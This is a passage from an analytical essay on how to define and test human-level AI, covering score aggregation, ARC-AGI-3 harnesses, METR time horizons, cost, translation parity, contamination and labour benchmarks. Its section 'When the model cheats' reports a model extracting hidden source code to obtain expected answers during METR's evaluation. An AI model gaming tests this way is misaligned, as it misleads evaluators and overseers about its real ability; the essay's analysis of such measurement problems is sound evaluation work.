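The comparison with machines supports a penalty for some weaknesses but not all, since a car can't move without an engine but goes just as fast without a radio. Fourati's formula treats all ten abilities alike, as if each were an engine. Suppose one person can't store long-term memories and another is profoundly deaf, and each gets zero for the affected ability and full marks for the other nine. The arithmetic mean gives both of them 90%, and Fourati's formula gives both about 38%. Any rule that treats the ten abilities alike gives these two people the same score, even though a deaf person can do most jobs and someone who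 forgets each day's events can do very few.

Researchers have also checked whether abilities go together in machines as they do in people. Reynolds cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models and 12 tests, in which models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. That pattern may not last, because according to Reynolds, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a single common factor explained 92% of the differences between models on four tests in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer calls the analysis preliminary, and four tests are too few to establish what else explained the differences.

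If models rank in the same order on every test, any sensible rule for combining the scores will keep that order. The choice of rule matters more as results on different tests become less correlated. But these correlations don't show which weaknesses disable a system. To find out, researchers would have to check whether systems that lack an ability fail at tasks that seem to need it.

A strict rule is also very sensitive to how its designer divides the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list memory storage and memory retrieval separately, whereas Google DeepMind's 2026 framework has one heading for memory. Averaging GPT-5's scores of 0 and 4 on those two abilities into a single score of 2 would raise its geometric mean over the resulting nine headings from 0% to 54%, but its arithmetic mean only from 57% to 61%.

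Dividing the abilities more finely has the opposite effect. Fourati shows that GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing falls almost to zero when he uses the geometric mean within that ability too, because GPT-5 scored zero on rhythm, musical judgment and distinguishing the sounds within words. He concludes that even 24% is an upper bound. One could equally conclude that anyone can push such a score towards zero by splitting abilities until some part is missing.

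Fourati argues that some imbalances matter, but he assumes how much they matter, that they matter equally for every ability, and that these ten headings are the right ones. He limits the exponent to between −1 and 1 because lower values push uneven profiles towards zero and a value of 1 can hide a severe weakness. This range is a sensible compromise, but it isn't evidence about how abilities combine.

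### Testing the median rule on people

A natural and seemingly modest threshold for human-level intelligence is doing at least as well as the median person on every ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a requirement covering every task remains coherent however uneven a system is. But a coherent threshold can still be too high or too low, and the simplest way to check is to apply it to people.

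Half of all people reach the median on any one ability. If the ten abilities were independent, (1/2)^10 of people, or one in 1,024, would reach it on all ten.

Human abilities are correlated, though. Suppose they follow a joint normal distribution in which every pair has a correlation of 0.5. We can simulate each person by drawing eleven independent numbers from the same normal distribution. Ten are strengths, one for each ability, and the eleventh is a general handicap. Each ability equals its own strength minus the handicap. The handicap contributes half the variance of every ability, so any two abilities have a correlation of 0.5.

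Suppose a person's score on each of ten abilities is a separate strength minus a handicap shared by all ten, and these eleven numbers are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The person is above the median on an ability if that strength exceeds the handicap, so being above the median on all ten requires the handicap to be the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is one in 11.

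The same reasoning gives the share of people who would pass a looser rule, because the handicap is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order.

| Abilities on which a person must reach the median | Independent abilities | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| all 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| at least 9 | 1% | 18% |
| at least 8 | 5% | 27% |
| at least 7 | 17% | 36% |
| at least 5 | 62% | 55% |

These figures are illustrations, since real correlations vary from pair to pair, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Even if all ten abilities were perfectly correlated, half of all people would fail. Under any more realistic assumption, a large majority would fail, even though the threshold is meant to describe people.

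Requiring full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery is probably an even stricter threshold. They explain that a score of 100% means mastery of every ability tested, whereas "well-educated" might suggest only a college degree.

Few people could meet the median rule, which requires a system to reach the human median at everything, so "human-level" is a misleading name for that standard. Someone could still defend the rule as a guarantee that a system can stand in for a typical person at any task, rather than as a description of a person. It is reasonable to want that guarantee from a replacement for a whole workforce.

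### Rules that fit the purpose

One remedy is to combine a low floor for each ability with a higher requirement for the average. Suppose the floor is the 1st percentile. At most 1% of people fall below it on any given ability, so at least 90% clear it on all ten, however the abilities are related. If a person's average must also be at least the median, between 40% and 50% of people pass both parts, which is about what a threshold for typical human ability should produce.

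Combining a floor for each ability with an average suits a decision to give a system varied work with little supervision, because a total failure in one area could do damage that strengths elsewhere wouldn't repair. The floors can differ between abilities. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026), a paper on measuring capacity for economic planning, cites the usual reason for limiting compensation, which is that strength in one dimension shouldn't erase a deficit in an essential one. Each floor therefore needs an argument that the ability is essential. There is a good argument for requiring a bookkeeping system to remember instructions, but none for requiring it to keep a beat.

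GPT-5 would presumably fail a floor on memory storage, since almost everyone can retain some new information. It is unclear whether it would pass on its average score. That score, 57%, is a share of full marks, and people would have to take the same tests to show whether it beats the median person.

Another remedy is to require a certain share of the abilities, such as eight out of ten. This suits claims that a system is "as good as people at most things", as well as bets and forecasts, where one badly designed item shouldn't block the whole result. The rule also needs a pass mark for each ability, and the verdict can depend heavily on that mark. GPT-5 scored at least 4 on eight of the ten abilities, but at least 7 on only four. The rule lets a system do arbitrarily badly on the abilities it fails, so it is a poor choice when some abilities are essential.

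The third option is to publish the profile without a verdict. This suits buyers as well as researchers, because buyers need to know whether a system can do their particular work. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) show how a buyer could use a profile. They compare an average score to the share of jumps a high jumper has cleared, which means little without knowing how high the bars were. Knowing that the athlete can clear two metres is more useful.

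Prunty and colleagues estimated how demanding a task each of six AI systems could handle on a range of basic capabilities. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was for their work. Combining the two gives a system a different score for each kind of work, so a weakness lowers its score more where the work depends on that capability. Results varied more between capabilities than between model families, which suggests that buyers should pay more attention to a system's capabilities than to its brand. The researchers caution that the scores show which uses are worth a trial, but not whether a system meets a job's minimum requirements.

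Even a profile leaves out a lot, because each entry is an average. Reynolds describes an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions. In a typical comparison, a model's overall score changed by less than one percentage point, while its scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average, some up and some down. A buyer who cares about a particular kind of question needs the results for that kind.

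A law, a contract or a bet needs a yes or a no, so a profile of scores isn't enough. Whoever drafts it should fix the rule for combining the scores before anyone runs the tests, because someone who picks the rule after seeing GPT-5's scores can report anything from 0% to 57%. Aguilera Briones credits Hendrycks and colleagues with a similar precaution, fixing their battery's ten headings in advance so that a system can't pass by excelling on a favourable few.

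## Fixing the conditions of the test

Even when a threshold fixes the people, the tasks and the aggregation rule, the same system can pass in one test and fail in another, because the result also depends on the software around the model, how often the model has to succeed, its budget and how the graders work.

### The harness

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

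The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses a key or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to learn how each one works by trying things. Most of the games are secret. Both of Astra's scores come from a set of 55 that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

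About ten people tried each game, and the human baseline *h* for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system that completes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a player who gets stuck on the last one can score at most 67%.

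A typical person would score well below 100%, because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. In ARC Prize's data on the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) finished the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. The secret games are harder for both people and machines, so the average there is probably lower. Astra's 62.7% is therefore worse than the people who completed each level, but probably better than the average person who tried.

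The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra loses its private reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes it writes down. With the Provider Adapter, its reasoning stays available between actions, and the software condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had argued for these features in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the secret games. The features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

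ARC Prize says it favors the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike and because a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The foundation also distrusts other harnesses because people can build their own intelligence into them. One harness, which outside researchers built around a few public games, raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize itself published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying people's moves.

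That objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains nothing about the games. OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products. These features also make the comparison with people fairer, because a human player remembers what they were thinking one move ago. Memory had a larger effect than more reasoning. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness.

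Which figure to use depends on whether the claim is about the model or the whole system. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, as long as both scores come from it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Whether a machine can learn these games as efficiently as people is a question about the whole system, so 99.9% is the better figure for answering it. The claim should then name the system, including its memory features.

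A harness can reasonably count as part of the system if users can get it and it helps on tasks its designers had never seen. A harness full of strategies for the test is human help. Tools raise a further problem. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own code. It built a maze solver for one game and added a program to predict patrol movements. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a good result in that set-up doesn't show parity with people who have the same tools.

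The test can also change. In April 2026, ARC Prize revised fifteen games when it changed the human baseline. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out that comparing scores from before and after that date mixes changes in the systems with changes in the test.

### Reliability and time

A system that completes a task once may fail at the next attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results at two success rates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It works as follows:

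1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from how long the task takes a person.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five.

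The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI system works. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Mythos Preview would therefore meet a threshold of "tasks that take an expert a working day" at 50% reliability but not at 80%.

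Higher reliability shortens the horizon much further. METR's curve has roughly the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, k is about 0.84. The same curve then gives a 90% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. The last figure is an extrapolation that nobody should rely on. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

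A 50% success rate can also mean either that a system succeeds half the time on each task or that its average over all tasks is 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed third. Anyone who sets a required success rate should say which meaning they intend.

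#### When the model cheats

The rule for cheating can matter even more than the success rate. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
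|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which suits an employer, who needs the work done as instructed. But a model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule can understate its ability. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids that problem but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR instead used other test results and the long-term trend to judge Sol's ability.

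Even without cheating, long horizons are hard to measure because few tasks are long enough. The version of the test that METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, and only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

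#### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Results were much worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

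Critics had long expected such a gap. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the original tasks involve no other people, can be scored automatically and rarely punish mistakes. He also considers the human sample too small and biased. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI. It finds that AI systems at OpenAI could handle only much shorter tasks, and that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It also says its task times fit a new employee or a freelancer better than someone who already knows the project.

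#### Ngo's time-relative definition

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, proposes making time part of the definition of AGI. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do each task. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures as well as experts do at a glance. A one-hour AGI would have to do well at exams and medical diagnosis, and a one-month AGI at projects such as founding a company. Ngo also extends the definition to systems that beat n experts working together for time t.

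This definition fixes the reference group, the level the system must reach, and the time people get. It splits one dispute into several smaller ones, because two people may agree that a system is a one-hour AGI and disagree only about whether it is a one-month AGI. It doesn't specify which tasks make up "most", or how much time and computing the machine may use. Ngo didn't limit the machine's computing because he expected that a system able to do a task could nearly always do it with a tiny share of the world's computers.

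A system with a METR horizon of 16 hours isn't necessarily a 16-hour AGI. METR's tasks come mainly from three technical fields, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Ngo's definition requires the experts' results as well as their times, but METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded, so a 50% horizon doesn't show how often an expert given the same 16 hours would have failed.

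### Cost

A threshold should specify whether the machine has to match people at any price or for no more than a person would cost, a distinction AI Impacts draws. An AI that reproduced human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would meet the first standard but replace almost no workers.

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 passes the first standard more easily than the second. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game costs about $35, and Astra costs roughly ten times as much. That is too expensive under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which allows five times the human cost. The ratio is rough, because the secret games are harder and people may finish fewer of them.

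The cost comparison between an AI system and a person depends heavily on which costs are counted. ARC Prize calculates that the energy a player's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. On that basis, Astra costs about half a million times as much as a person. But this compares Astra's commercial price with only the brain's energy cost, and hiring a person costs more than that.

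Machines can look much cheaper on other tasks. According to Redwood Research, current leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of the human cost. This share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer, though the philosopher Toby Ord had warned that it might. If costs grow faster than horizons, part of the apparent progress comes from spending more, and the best systems become less competitive with people even as they do longer tasks.

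A single ratio can still mislead, because it may depend on the budget. METR (2026) therefore proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than the machine. It tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 in labour. Six AI models then tried to improve a highly optimised entry, each with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best model was better value than a person on a budget of $1,000, but worse on a budget of $10,000. METR stresses that the estimate of human cost is very uncertain.

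Systems that appear to take the same test can also have different computing limits. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists results on ARC-AGI-3 under two sets of rules. One gives entrants a single graphics processor for nine hours with no outside connection, and the other allows unlimited use of commercial models. A low score under the first set may be as impressive as a high score under the second.

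### A false claim of human parity

In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that a machine had matched professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time, without knowing which came from a machine, and the machine's scores met that threshold.

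Two groups re-examined the same machine's output later that year. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators preferred the machine version about 50% of the time and the human version about 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they read whole documents, they preferred the human version 52% of the time and the machine version 37%. A reader who sees one sentence can't notice that a company's name changes in the next, or that "she" has become "he". The translators also found the human versions more fluent, even in single sentences.

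In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues found another problem with the test. About half of the "Chinese" sentences had been translated from English for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it is easier to translate back into English. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and were better at distinguishing the human translations from the machine ones. Some of the human translations contained mistakes, which had made the baseline easier to match.

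Hassan and colleagues had applied their own rule correctly, but the rule was too weak to support the words "human parity". Similar weaknesses should raise doubts about other claims:

- The graders lack the skill to notice the difference between good work and excellent work.
- They see fragments, although users will rely on the whole.
- The test material is easier than the real work.
- The human work is careless or full of errors.
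- The claim treats "no significant difference" as proof of equality.
- The headline covers a whole profession, but the test covered one kind of task.

A better statistical rule starts with the largest deficit that still counts as parity. Suppose it is 3 points out of 100, and the machine scores 1 point below people, with a confidence interval from 6 points below to 4 above. The difference isn't significant, but the machine hasn't shown parity either, because it could be 6 points worse. It would pass if the lower end of the interval were less than 3 points below people. Testing more items narrows the interval, so a machine whose true deficit is under 3 points is more likely to pass a larger test.

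Machine translation has since improved a great deal. In the annual WMT competition, which now uses professional graders and longer passages, the best systems have matched or beaten the human reference translations for some pairs of languages. Results still vary with the language and the kind of text. The 2024 report is titled *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*, and the title of the 2025 report urges colleagues to stop using easy test sets. A claim of parity for news translated from English into German may well be sound today, but it would be little evidence of parity for a Bhojpuri radio interview.

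### Test items seen in training

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include items from the test. Suppose a model has seen a share c of the items and answers all of those correctly. If its overall score is s, its score on the unseen items is

(s − c) / (1 − c).

If a model scores 80% on a test, had already seen 30% of the items, and answered all of those correctly, its score on the remaining items is about 71%. If the human baseline is 75%, the model appears to beat people but does worse than they do on new questions.

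Keeping test items secret doesn't stop a developer from training a model on similar ones, and ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC, intentionally or not. While working on a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the colours ARC assigns them, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC-style data, though it doesn't show that the data included the secret puzzles.

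The designers of ARC-AGI-3 made its secret games unlike the public ones, and they don't count results on the public games as evidence of progress towards AGI. That protection weakens with use, because testing a commercial model means sending the secret games to its developer's computers. ARC Prize therefore calls the set it uses for these tests only "semi-private", and keeps another 55 games under tighter control for its own competition. A tester who suspects contamination can switch to replacement items that people find equally hard. If the model does much worse on those, its original score was probably inflated.

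### A checklist

Whoever sets the threshold should write down the following before anyone runs the test:

- The exact model, its reasoning setting, its harness and the version of the test. If the testers try several settings, they should publish every result as well as the best.
- The tools, notes and memory that the system and the people may each use, with a reason for any difference.
- How long the people have, and whether the machine has a time limit too.
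- The success rate, the number of attempts, and whether the rate applies to every task or to the average.
- What counts as cheating, who looks for it, and how it affects the score.
- The highest acceptable cost as a multiple of the human cost. Both sides of the comparison should include failed attempts and the cost of checking the work.
- Who grades the work, what qualifies them, and how much context they see. They shouldn't know which answers came from the machine.
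- The largest deficit that still counts as parity, and the number of items needed to detect it.
- Who has had access to the items, and how many new ones the testers will add to check for contamination.

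## Reasons for a high threshold

People who favour a high threshold would call a system human-level only if it reliably matches capable people on nearly all mental tasks. This standard sets separate requirements for the level of skill ("capable people"), the range of tasks ("nearly all") and the success rate ("reliably"), and an argument for one may not support the others.

### Who holds this position

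Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets one of the highest thresholds. In interviews in 2025, he described AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of human brains, including those of exceptional people. One of his tests is whether a system that knew only what physicists knew in the early 1900s could come up with relativity, as Einstein did. He would also have experts look for obvious flaws. He said a team should need months to find one, whereas anyone could find one within minutes in the systems available in 2025.

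Gary Marcus puts more weight on reliability. In 2022, he defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He also co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires full marks on all ten abilities of a well-educated adult. Yann LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised too, but his conditions for human-level AI are demanding. The system must understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

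François Chollet requires a lower level of skill but allows no gaps. In December 2024, he wrote that we would know AGI had arrived when nobody could still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applied a similar standard to GPT-6 Astra. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said he was very confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

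These researchers disagree widely about which people a system must match, but they all think an obvious gap in its abilities rules out the label. A gap can also matter under a less demanding threshold. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, asks only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

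### What a test score predicts

One argument for a high threshold concerns validity, which is how much a test score tells us about abilities that the test doesn't measure:

1. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, but machines needn't.
2. A given score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person.
3. Machines should therefore have to meet a higher threshold than people.

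Chess is the best-known example of a task that turned out to require less general intelligence than people expected. In 1958, the early chess programmers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat everyone would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. Hofstadter concluded that chess required less thought than he had believed. Critics call this kind of reversal moving the bar.

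Arithmetic shows why the prediction failed. If scores on two tests have correlation r, someone who scores z standard deviations above average on one is expected to score rz standard deviations above average on the other. A 2016 review by Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and reasoning ability. A player three standard deviations above average at chess would therefore be expected to be about 0.72 standard deviations above average at reasoning, which is better than 76% of players. For machines built only to play chess, r is close to zero, so rz is too, however large z is.

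Chess therefore supports the first two steps of the argument but not the third. Today's chess programs are far stronger than Deep Blue but no better at anything else, so requiring stronger chess would not have tested Deep Blue's other abilities. Asking it to summarise a newspaper article would have shown at once that its abilities were narrow. A broader test is therefore needed, because success on tasks drawn at random from a large pool is evidence about performance on the rest of the pool, however the tasks are correlated.

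This remedy only works if the pool resembles what people care about. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, points out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train systems for them. A tester can respond by including work that takes an expert to judge and by keeping the tasks secret. These changes make the test broader and less predictable, but they give no reason to compare the system with capable people instead of ordinary ones.

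### Abilities that every adult has

A gap can also matter in itself, whatever it predicts about other tasks. The usual example is continued learning:

1. Every competent adult keeps learning. A new bookkeeper who hears on Monday that a client always pays late still knows it on Friday, and makes fewer mistakes after three months than in the first week.
2. A standard language model stops learning in this way when its training ends. It starts each new session without any memory of the last unless other software supplies one, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories.
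3. A system that lacks an ability every competent adult has is not comparable to a competent adult.
4. Such a system is therefore not human-level.

Henry Molaison is a difficult case for the third premise. In 1953, a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards, he could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events, and he could forget a visitor within minutes. But he still held conversations and did crosswords, and two years after the operation his IQ was 112, which is above average. Few people would say that he no longer had human-level intelligence.

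A defender of the argument can reply that Molaison was intelligent but couldn't live independently, and that other people looked after him for the rest of his life. Both are true, so the verdict depends on what "human-level" is supposed to describe. Someone without lasting memory can reason well about the problem in front of them but can't run a three-month project. A claim about how well a system answers exam questions doesn't need the third premise, but a claim that it can do what a colleague does needs something close to it.

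#### Whether notes can replace memory

In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, because he always has it, trusts it and consults it without hesitation. By the same reasoning, a language model with a store of notes can have lasting memory even though the model doesn't change.

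There is some evidence that this works over short periods. Astra got its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept its reasoning available between moves. ARC Prize found that once a frontier system understands how a game works, it generally finishes in about as many actions as people take. ARC Prize had expected that an AI might need far more exploration than a person, even when it solved a game.

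A game is much shorter than a job, though, and notes preserve facts better than skills. People can't learn to play the violin just by reading about it. Similarly, a model with notes may have a record of every practice session and still not improve at the task. Molaison, by contrast, got better over several days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember having practised.

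Testers could find out whether a system learns on the job as well as people do by giving it and some new employees the same job for three months, with the same feedback, and comparing how much each improves. If the system used its notes to improve as much as the employees did, its unusual kind of memory would make no practical difference, and this argument for a high threshold would no longer apply to it.

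### Doing people's jobs

Supporters of a high threshold also argue that a system with mental abilities comparable to a person's should be able to do any job that requires only mental work. If employers still need a person for such a job, in their view, the system must lack something that the person has. Nilsson's employment test relies on the same idea. Two benchmarks that measure how well AI systems do paid work have produced very different results.

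#### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly as freelancers on Upwork. Hendrycks is one of the senior authors. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 29 hours. The median price was $200 and the average was $633.

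An AI system receives the client's brief and input files and produces a finished piece of work. Human graders compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The graders agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost everything fails. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time.

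The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, lists the top five systems on 10 November.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
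| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini Argon 4 | 17.1% |

With 240 projects, the margin of error for Fable 5.2 is about six percentage points, and the difference between Opus 5.5 and Astra is a single project.

Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. The first systems had one hour per project and little of the necessary software. By July, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised each draft. Better conditions alone don't explain the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 had much more time and software than the first systems but scored only 4%.

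#### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 mostly digital occupations. These have the highest total pay among such occupations in each of the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

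For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by the AI and a human expert. They may sometimes have guessed which work was the AI's, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best result, 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

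Equal quality corresponds to a score above 50% here, because ties count for both workers. If two equally good workers tie a share t of the time, each wins or ties (1 + t)/2 of the comparisons, which is 57% when t is 14%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that. Its work on these tasks was better than the human expert's more than twice as often as it was worse.

#### Why the results diverged

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index. In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

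| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | mostly past freelance projects | written by experts for the test |
| Typical output | designs, 3D models, video, audio | text, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Graders' question | Is the AI's work at least as good? | Which is better, or are they equal? |

The low scores on the Remote Labor Index have been attributed to its longer projects and to AI's general weakness with images, sound and video. Later results favour the second explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index don't fall as the human completion time rises. Systems could finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music. Human completion time is evidently a much weaker guide to how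 hard a project is for AI than to how hard it is for people.

The types of work that AI does well also suggest that content is the main cause. On the Remote Labor Index, AI does best at audio, logos and advertisements, writing reports, and finding and organising data. The report and data tasks are close to what GDPval tests. AI does worst at projects with many parts that have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

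Part of the gap came from the software available in the test. The computers used for the Remote Labor Index ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so the systems had to use less capable alternatives. A freelancer with the same computer might have struggled too.

#### What both tests leave out

Neither test lets the AI talk to a client, and both supply everything it needs in advance, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it did worse. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even an AI with near-perfect scores would change how people do these jobs without replacing them, as has happened with programming. Workers would spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

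Epoch AI has tried to fill this gap with tasks from its own office, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the AI has to gather its own context. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. A report that earns two-thirds of the marks may still need a person to finish it, so this score doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

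#### Employability and intelligence

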